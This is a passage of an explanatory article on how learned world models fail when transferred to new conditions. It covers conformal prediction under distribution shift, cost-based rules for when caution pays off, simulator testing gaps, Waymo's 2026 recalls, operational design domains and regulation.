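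This argument requires the ten errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. On the slippery road the new error is 14 m, so it is always the largest. The interval from 12.6 to 15.4 m then misses the true value every time, although it is still labelled 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so if one stop in ten took place on a slippery road, 90% intervals could contain every dry stop and none of the slippery ones.

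### Corrections for shift

Under covariate shift, engineers can reweight the past errors. If motorway stops are five times as common in the target as in the source, each past error from a motorway stop counts five times as much. A classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs can estimate these weights before anyone has measured outcomes in the target.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested this with a released world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. Past errors came mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, which the model predicted less well. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 55.0% of the time, and reweighting the past errors raised coverage to 90.9%. After reweighting, however, 500 past errors carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at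 five made better use of the data but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

Reweighting works only if the source data include every kind of situation in the target, and if the same state and action lead to the same outcomes in both. It can't correct for a change in friction, because none of the nine dry-road errors is close to 14 m and reweighting doesn't change the size of an error.

Another correction widens the intervals to allow for a limited shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this for planning among other moving agents. For example, if the total variation distance between source and target is at most 0.05, a 95% interval still contains the truth at least 90% of the time. The correction requires knowing that limit, and no allowance is enough when the distance is 1, as it is when errors are at most 1.4 m in the source and 14 m in the target.

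Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each prediction, it updates the permitted miss rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the rate from 0.1 to 0.055, then to 0.01, then below zero, where the interval becomes unlimited. Each success raises the rate by 0.005. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 19/T, however the environment changes.

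That guarantee holds without exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average. It allows 29 misses in 100 predictions, and all of them could come just after the road becomes slippery. The method also needs each outcome promptly, which is easy when predicting a car's speed but hard in a factory that measures one wafer in 20. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a controller needs intervals several steps ahead while its model is changing.

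Caution can itself cause a shift. A car that leaves a larger gap because its prediction intervals have widened may encourage other drivers to cut in, so that past errors no longer represent the traffic it faces. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) recalibrates repeatedly to follow such changes and gives conditions under which the process stabilizes.

### False alarms, missed alarms and safe responses

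At ten predictions a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Real changes may also be rare. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 is slippery, and a detector with rates like ACTI's per-step rates catches 95% of the slippery stretches and wrongly flags 12.8% of the others. It would raise about 135 false alarms for every correct one.

Averaging the score over several steps reduces false alarms but delays correct ones. In one of Mittag and colleagues' comparisons, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's ranking score from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 5.6 m during those four extra steps.

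Uneventful driving can also cause missed alarms. If a car has only braked gently, a low surprise score doesn't show that the road is dry.

After an alarm, the safest response is one whose outcome doesn't depend on the property in doubt. If friction may be low, a car should brake gently rather than as hard as it can. Slowing from 50 to 35 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 25 m and works on both the dry and the slippery road. A factory can hold the next wafers and measure one. An alarm can also start retraining, as in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), where a simple threshold on prediction error detects the change.

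Cao and Bansal's system responds more gradually. It uses adaptive conformal inference to set a radius around each predicted latent state, finds the most dangerous state within that radius, and switches to a cautious backup policy if that state looks too unsafe. It intervenes earlier when recent errors are larger. They tested it on recorded movements of a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, it rescued twice as many otherwise failing throws as the best competing method.

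Too much caution can keep a robot from finishing its task. In one simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. A competing method that treated high disagreement as unsafe had the fewest failures after the conditions changed, but the arm often stalled and never finished. Cao and Bansal's method also left more episodes unfinished after the change, partly because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

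The formal guarantee is weak at the settings used on the real robot. It ensures with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. It also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold once the backup policy makes movements absent from those runs.

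## What wrong predictions cost in safety decisions

How cautious a robot should be depends on how bad it is to leave a task unfinished because it stops at every alarm, compared with eventually breaking something because it ignores them. These consequences can differ greatly even when the prediction errors are the same size.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h relies on a world model trained on dry roads, which predicts that it can stop in 14 m. The car therefore starts braking 20 m from a stalled van, with 6 m to spare. If the friction coefficient is actually 0.35, it needs 28 m. Its speed v on reaching the van follows from

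v² = 13.9² − 2 × 0.35 × 9.81 × 20 ≈ 56,

so it hits the van at about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h.

Now suppose the model was trained on slippery roads and the car is on a dry one. The model predicts 28 m, so the car starts braking 34 m from the van. If it brakes just hard enough to stop in the same place as it would have with the right prediction, it gets there about one second later. Both models are wrong by 14 m, so training that minimises squared error penalises the two mistakes equally.

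The damage doesn't grow steadily with the error either. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the dry-road prediction is nearly 6 m too short, but the car still stops 30 cm from the van. At 0.4 the prediction is 10.6 m too short, and the car hits the van at 22 km/h.

### When caution is worth its cost

The car's controller has to set the braking time before it has data on whether the road is slippery. Let p be the probability that the road is slippery, H the harm from the collision and D the harm from the delay.

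| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake 20 m away | 0 | H |
| Brake 34 m away | D | D |

Braking late costs pH on average, and braking early costs D on either road. Braking early is therefore better when pH > D, or

p > D/H.

If caution only reduces the harm from H to h, the threshold becomes D/(H − h).

If, for illustration, the occupants' time is worth $20 an hour and the collision would cost $200,000, including injuries, one second of delay costs about half a cent. The car should therefore brake early unless the chance of a slippery road is below one in 36 million. In practice, it should always brake early for an obstacle it can already see.

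Whether to slow down for a whole trip is less clear. A 10 km trip takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and 17 minutes at 35 km/h, so the slower speed costs $1.71. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 an obstacle appears 20 m ahead. At 35 km/h the car can stop in time on either road, but at 50 km/h it can stop in time only on the dry road. Collisions at the higher speed then cost an average of $20 per trip on a slippery road, so slowing down is worthwhile if the probability that the road is slippery is above 1.71/20, or 8.6%. Valuing the collision at $20,000 would raise this threshold to 86%, so the decision depends heavily on how the company values injuries.

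The same figures can be used to value a measurement. With a 10% chance that the road is slippery, driving at 50 km/h costs $2.00 per trip on average and driving at 35 km/h costs $1.71. If the car could first do a perfectly reliable brake test on an empty stretch, it would slow down only on the slippery road, and the average cost would fall to $0.17. The test is therefore worth about $1.54 per trip, well above the cost of the few seconds it takes.

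The rule needs a realistic p, and a transferred model may not provide one. The dry-road model assigns almost no probability to a slippery road, so a planner that takes p from the model will always drive at 50 km/h. Engineers can instead estimate p from local weather and road records, even if they can't correct the model.

### Three routes from a wrong prediction to harm

In the braking example, a wrong prediction guides an action directly. In a simulator, a wrong prediction can let an unsafe system pass its tests. In a factory, it can cause a bad product to be released or a machine to be damaged.

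Suppose a company tests its braking software in a learned simulator in which every road has a friction coefficient of 0.7, and the software stops the car in time in all 3,000 simulated emergencies. By a standard statistical rule, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% here, but only for roads like the simulated ones. If 5% of real roads have a coefficient of 0.35 and the software brakes too late to stop on all of them, the real failure rate is 5%. More tests in the same simulator would make the company more confident that the rate is low, but would not reveal these failures, because none of the simulated roads have the lower friction.

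A simulator that makes surfaces too slippery would reject safe software, which wastes engineering time but hurts nobody. Developers are also likely to notice that mistake, because they investigate failed tests more closely than passed ones. In WorldOracle, some models showed a gripper holding fruit that the real gripper had missed. Nobody would investigate an error like that if the simulator were the only test.

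In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reviewed world models for driving and robotics and catalogued their typical faults. They judged generated scenes on visual quality, consistency over time, physics, traffic rules and whether the scene followed the user's instructions. The faults included traffic lights floating in the air and a car suddenly appearing from the back of a truck. They scored six models on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic, and all six averaged between 2.3 and 2.7.

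Those averages are a poor guide to safety because they weight appearance as heavily as physics. MagicDriveDiT had the best average, at 2.7, but Panacea scored higher on both physics (3.0 against 2.9) and traffic rules (2.7 against 2.4). AI models did the scoring, and Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable. A score for plausible physics also wouldn't reveal a wrong friction coefficient, because a car that stops in 14 m looks natural even if the distance is wrong.

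The review also covers robot control systems, including some that most researchers would call policies. One of them, Octo, moved the correct object in 47.9% of standard simulated tasks and put it in the right place in 16.0%. With new instructions, such as placing an object beside a plate instead of on it, these rates fell to 16% and 0%. RT-1-X's rates rose from 16.5% and 1.7% on the standard tasks to 29.3% and 4% with the new instructions, which put it ahead of Octo.

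### Bad wafers and broken tools

A factory that uses virtual metrology to decide which wafers to measure can apply the same rule as the car. If measuring a wafer costs $50 and continuing to process a bad wafer wastes $5,000, measuring is worthwhile when the chance that the wafer is bad exceeds 1%.

Suppose trenches must measure between 485 and 515 nanometres, and the model's errors on the first chamber have a standard deviation of 5 nanometres. If the model predicts 500, the chance of a bad wafer is about 0.3%, so the factory releases the wafer without measuring it. The second chamber's gas meter reads 3% high, as in the earlier example, and its trenches average 485 nanometres, so half the wafers are bad even though the model still predicts 500. If the factory measures one wafer in 20, the bad ones among the 19 in between cost it an average of $47,500.

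Real losses from undetected quality problems can be far larger. In February 2019, TSMC, the biggest contract chipmaker, announced that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, had contained an unwanted polymer and spoiled wafers at one of its factories. The company estimated that it would lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter, though it expected to make up the production in the next. In 2011, Intel discovered that a chipset it had already shipped had a flaw that could make some disk connections deteriorate over time. It estimated $300 million in lost revenue and $700 million for repairs and replacements.

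Neither company blamed a learned model. The cases show how much a company can lose by releasing a product based on a wrong quality estimate, whether the estimate comes from a neural network or from ordinary tests. No comparable public figure seems to exist for a loss caused by virtual metrology.

In machining, treating steel as aluminium is more likely to damage the machine than the reverse. Removing 5 cm³ of metal per second takes about 3.5 kilowatts in aluminium and 10 in steel. If a model trained on aluminium is used to set that rate for a steel part on a machine with an 8-kilowatt spindle, the cut may stall the spindle or break the tool. Treating aluminium as steel would limit the rate to 4 cm³ per second, the most the spindle can remove in steel, and the job would take longer than necessary.

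### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled its driverless cars several times in 2026. In such a recall, the company files a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and then changes the software or restricts where the cars drive.

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported from San Antonio, Texas, that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

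The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. As of 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. Six took place in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the other seven, on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo describes the defect as failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

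Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

These changes did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because construction workers were present in the zones the cars had entered (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and issued a new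 recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Neither the flood filing nor the construction-zone filing attributes the incidents to a world model or to transfer between cities. Waymo left the cause field blank in both. The company uses the Waymo World Model for simulation, but the filings don't mention the model or whether simulated tests had covered these situations. Phoenix and the Bay Area are also among Waymo's oldest markets. San Antonio is newer, but the flood filing doesn't connect the incident to that.

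The Chinese publication 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* ("Why do world models for autonomous driving get stuck at roadworks?"), also warns against treating the recalls simply as a world-model defect. It points out that missing a closure sign is mainly a perception failure, while seeing the danger but ranking it too low is a planning failure. Either failure can put a car in the same closed lane, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the faulty component.

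### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. Waymo's flood remedy narrowed the ODD, which the filing calls the "approved scope of operation". This took less than a day, while a permanent fix was still unfinished weeks later. The main advantage of an ODD is that a company can stop using a system where it is unreliable without first working out how to repair it.

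A self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD) can exclude only conditions that somebody can recognise in time. A company can keep cars off a road when forecasters expect a flood, and it can mark planned roadworks on a map. It can't plan for cones that a crew put out an hour ago, so the car has to recognise them itself. Low friction is even harder to recognise, because the car may not detect it until it brakes hard.

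The same operational design domain (ODD) description can also cover different physical conditions in a new place. "Dry roads below 50 km/h" doesn't specify friction, which Müller and Müller's measurements showed varies a good deal even on dry asphalt. For a transferred model, a useful ODD would also state the hidden properties that the model's predictions depend on, such as a friction coefficient of at least 0.6. The company would then have to check that property in the new city before relying on the old tests.

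Factories need similar limits, though they seldom use the term. A virtual metrology model might be valid for one recipe in one chamber, for up to 200 wafers after a clean. Using it in another chamber takes it outside those limits, even if all the sensor readings look normal.

### Prediction and assurance

Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good prediction is not enough to show that a system is safe. Safety assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended setting. That confidence depends on assumptions about sensors, weather and operating limits. World models usually don't represent these assumptions explicitly, so nobody can inspect them or check whether they still hold.

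The one-weight braking model, for example, assumes a dry road. An engineer who tests it on another dry road will get excellent predictions but won't find out how the model performs when the road isn't dry.

Zou also argues that assurance needs causal reasoning. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how safety would change if visibility alone got worse. Zou proposes a "structural causal world model" as the remedy but leaves it to a later article. Explicit causes would make it easier to see what a prediction depends on, but they wouldn't supply missing measurements, such as the friction of a particular road.

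Engineers therefore have to keep checking their assumptions after a system enters service. A car that passed its tests in clear weather has to detect that visibility has fallen and then work out whether it can still drive safely. The car in the flood detected the water but slowed down when it should have stopped.

### Validating a system in a new place

Waymo enters new cities in stages, first with trials on closed courses and then with phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). For a world model, a sensible first step would be an audit of sensors, units and commands, like the one that found the milling machines' mismatches. Engineers would then compare the model's predictions with local recordings, including the hard stops and tight gaps where errors matter most. Next, they could have the system make decisions without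 carrying them out, then give it control under supervision, and remove the supervision only if its mistakes were rare and mild enough.

Counting accidents is a very slow way to validate a system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers. No company can drive that far in each new city before opening there, so companies have to combine their records elsewhere with local tests of whatever might be different.

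Measuring physical quantities is much faster than counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of wafers from a new chamber are bad, a factory would need about 300 good wafers in a row. But if trench depth varies by 5 nanometres from wafer to wafer, the average of ten measured wafers is accurate to about 1.6 nanometres, which is easily enough to reveal a 15-nanometre shift. Similarly, a few dozen measured decelerations can show that a city's asphalt is slippery long before it causes a crash.

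Engineers also need to check that a repair works. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo software update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. 具身研习社 suggests rebuilding each incident in simulation with different speeds, cone positions and surrounding traffic, to check that the repaired system can handle similar incidents as well as the original. It also describes a "seesaw effect", found by researchers at Tsinghua University and in Michigan, in which safety training improves performance in some situations and worsens it in others. Engineers therefore need to repeat the old tests too. Some tests have to take place on real roads, because simulated ones are only as accurate as the simulator.

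### What regulators require

US federal regulation of vehicle defects works mostly after the fact. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. Waymo decided on the flood recall on 24 April and reported it five working days later, on 1 May, the date given in NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The report and its later amendments describe what went wrong and the company's response, but the empty cause fields show that they needn't contain much that would help another company avoid the same fault.

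California also requires a permit, and applicants have to state their operational design domain (ODD). The state can quickly narrow the permit if it finds an imminent hazard. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. The state has not set a deadline or published a numerical standard.

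European rules require more evidence in advance. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, and the vehicle must be able to detect when it reaches the limits of that domain. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must also show that the simulation is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. This requirement directly addresses the danger of a wrong simulator, but a comparison on a dry test track would not reveal errors on a wet street. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver.

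From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning. A virtual metrology model that only estimates wafer quality would normally fall outside this rule because it protects the product, not the operator. The factory and its customers therefore have to decide how much evidence they want.

These rules regulate the complete system and set no numerical limit on how much worse a world model's predictions may become in a new environment. This makes sense because a poor prediction is harmless if the vehicle never acts on it, but it leaves the company to work out which of the model's assumptions to retest.

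### Waiting for local evidence

The best reason to wait is that a company can't know how much a move has worsened its system's performance until it measures the effect. LAW's open-loop collision rate rose nineteenfold between Boston and Singapore, and its score on a mixed test set did not show the increase. If a driverless service got worse in a similar way, the first people to discover it might be pedestrians or road workers who never agreed to take part.

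The best reason not to delay deployment in a new city is that people will keep driving there in the meantime. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. If that held in the new city, each year of delay would leave riders with more than five times as many injury-causing crashes as they would have in Waymo's cars. The figures come from the company and describe places and conditions where it already operates. Even so, the cars' rate of injury-causing crashes would have to rise more than fivefold in the new city before they became as dangerous as human drivers.

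The earlier decision rule applies here too. Count the injury-causing crashes that human drivers would have on the same trips as 1. If the system transfers well, launching it avoids 0.82 of them. If it transfers badly, suppose that it has five times as many crashes as human drivers, which adds 4. With a probability p of bad transfer, launching is better than waiting when

0.82(1 − p) > 4p,

or when p is below 17%.

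Suppose the company monitors the cars and withdraws them after a tenth of the planned driving if they are doing badly. The extra harm falls from 4 to 0.4, and launching is better for any p below 67%. This is a strong argument for small, closely watched launches. It holds only if problems show up quickly, so the company has to track hard braking, near misses and prediction errors instead of waiting for injuries. The company also has to act on what it finds, or a regulator has to make it act.

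Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptable around roadworks, where a few people bear most of the risk. California's order reflects this by taking Waymo off freeways but leaving its service on ordinary streets running. Such a restriction makes trips take longer and moves them onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians than freeways. But it is far less disruptive than withdrawing the whole service, and it can end as soon as the company has evidence that its cars are safe in the excluded conditions.

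Broad restrictions make the most sense when the hidden property could cause severe harm and nobody has measured it locally. A few days of brake tests and supervised driving are a short delay for a service that may run for years. Requiring hundreds of millions of local miles first would postpone the launch so long that the delay itself would probably cause deaths.

Waiting is easier to justify in a factory, because the old procedure of measuring wafers is safe but expensive, and the model can run alongside it without controlling anything. At $50 each, measuring the first 300 wafers from the second chamber would cost $15,000, less than a third of what the 19 unmeasured wafers cost in the earlier example.
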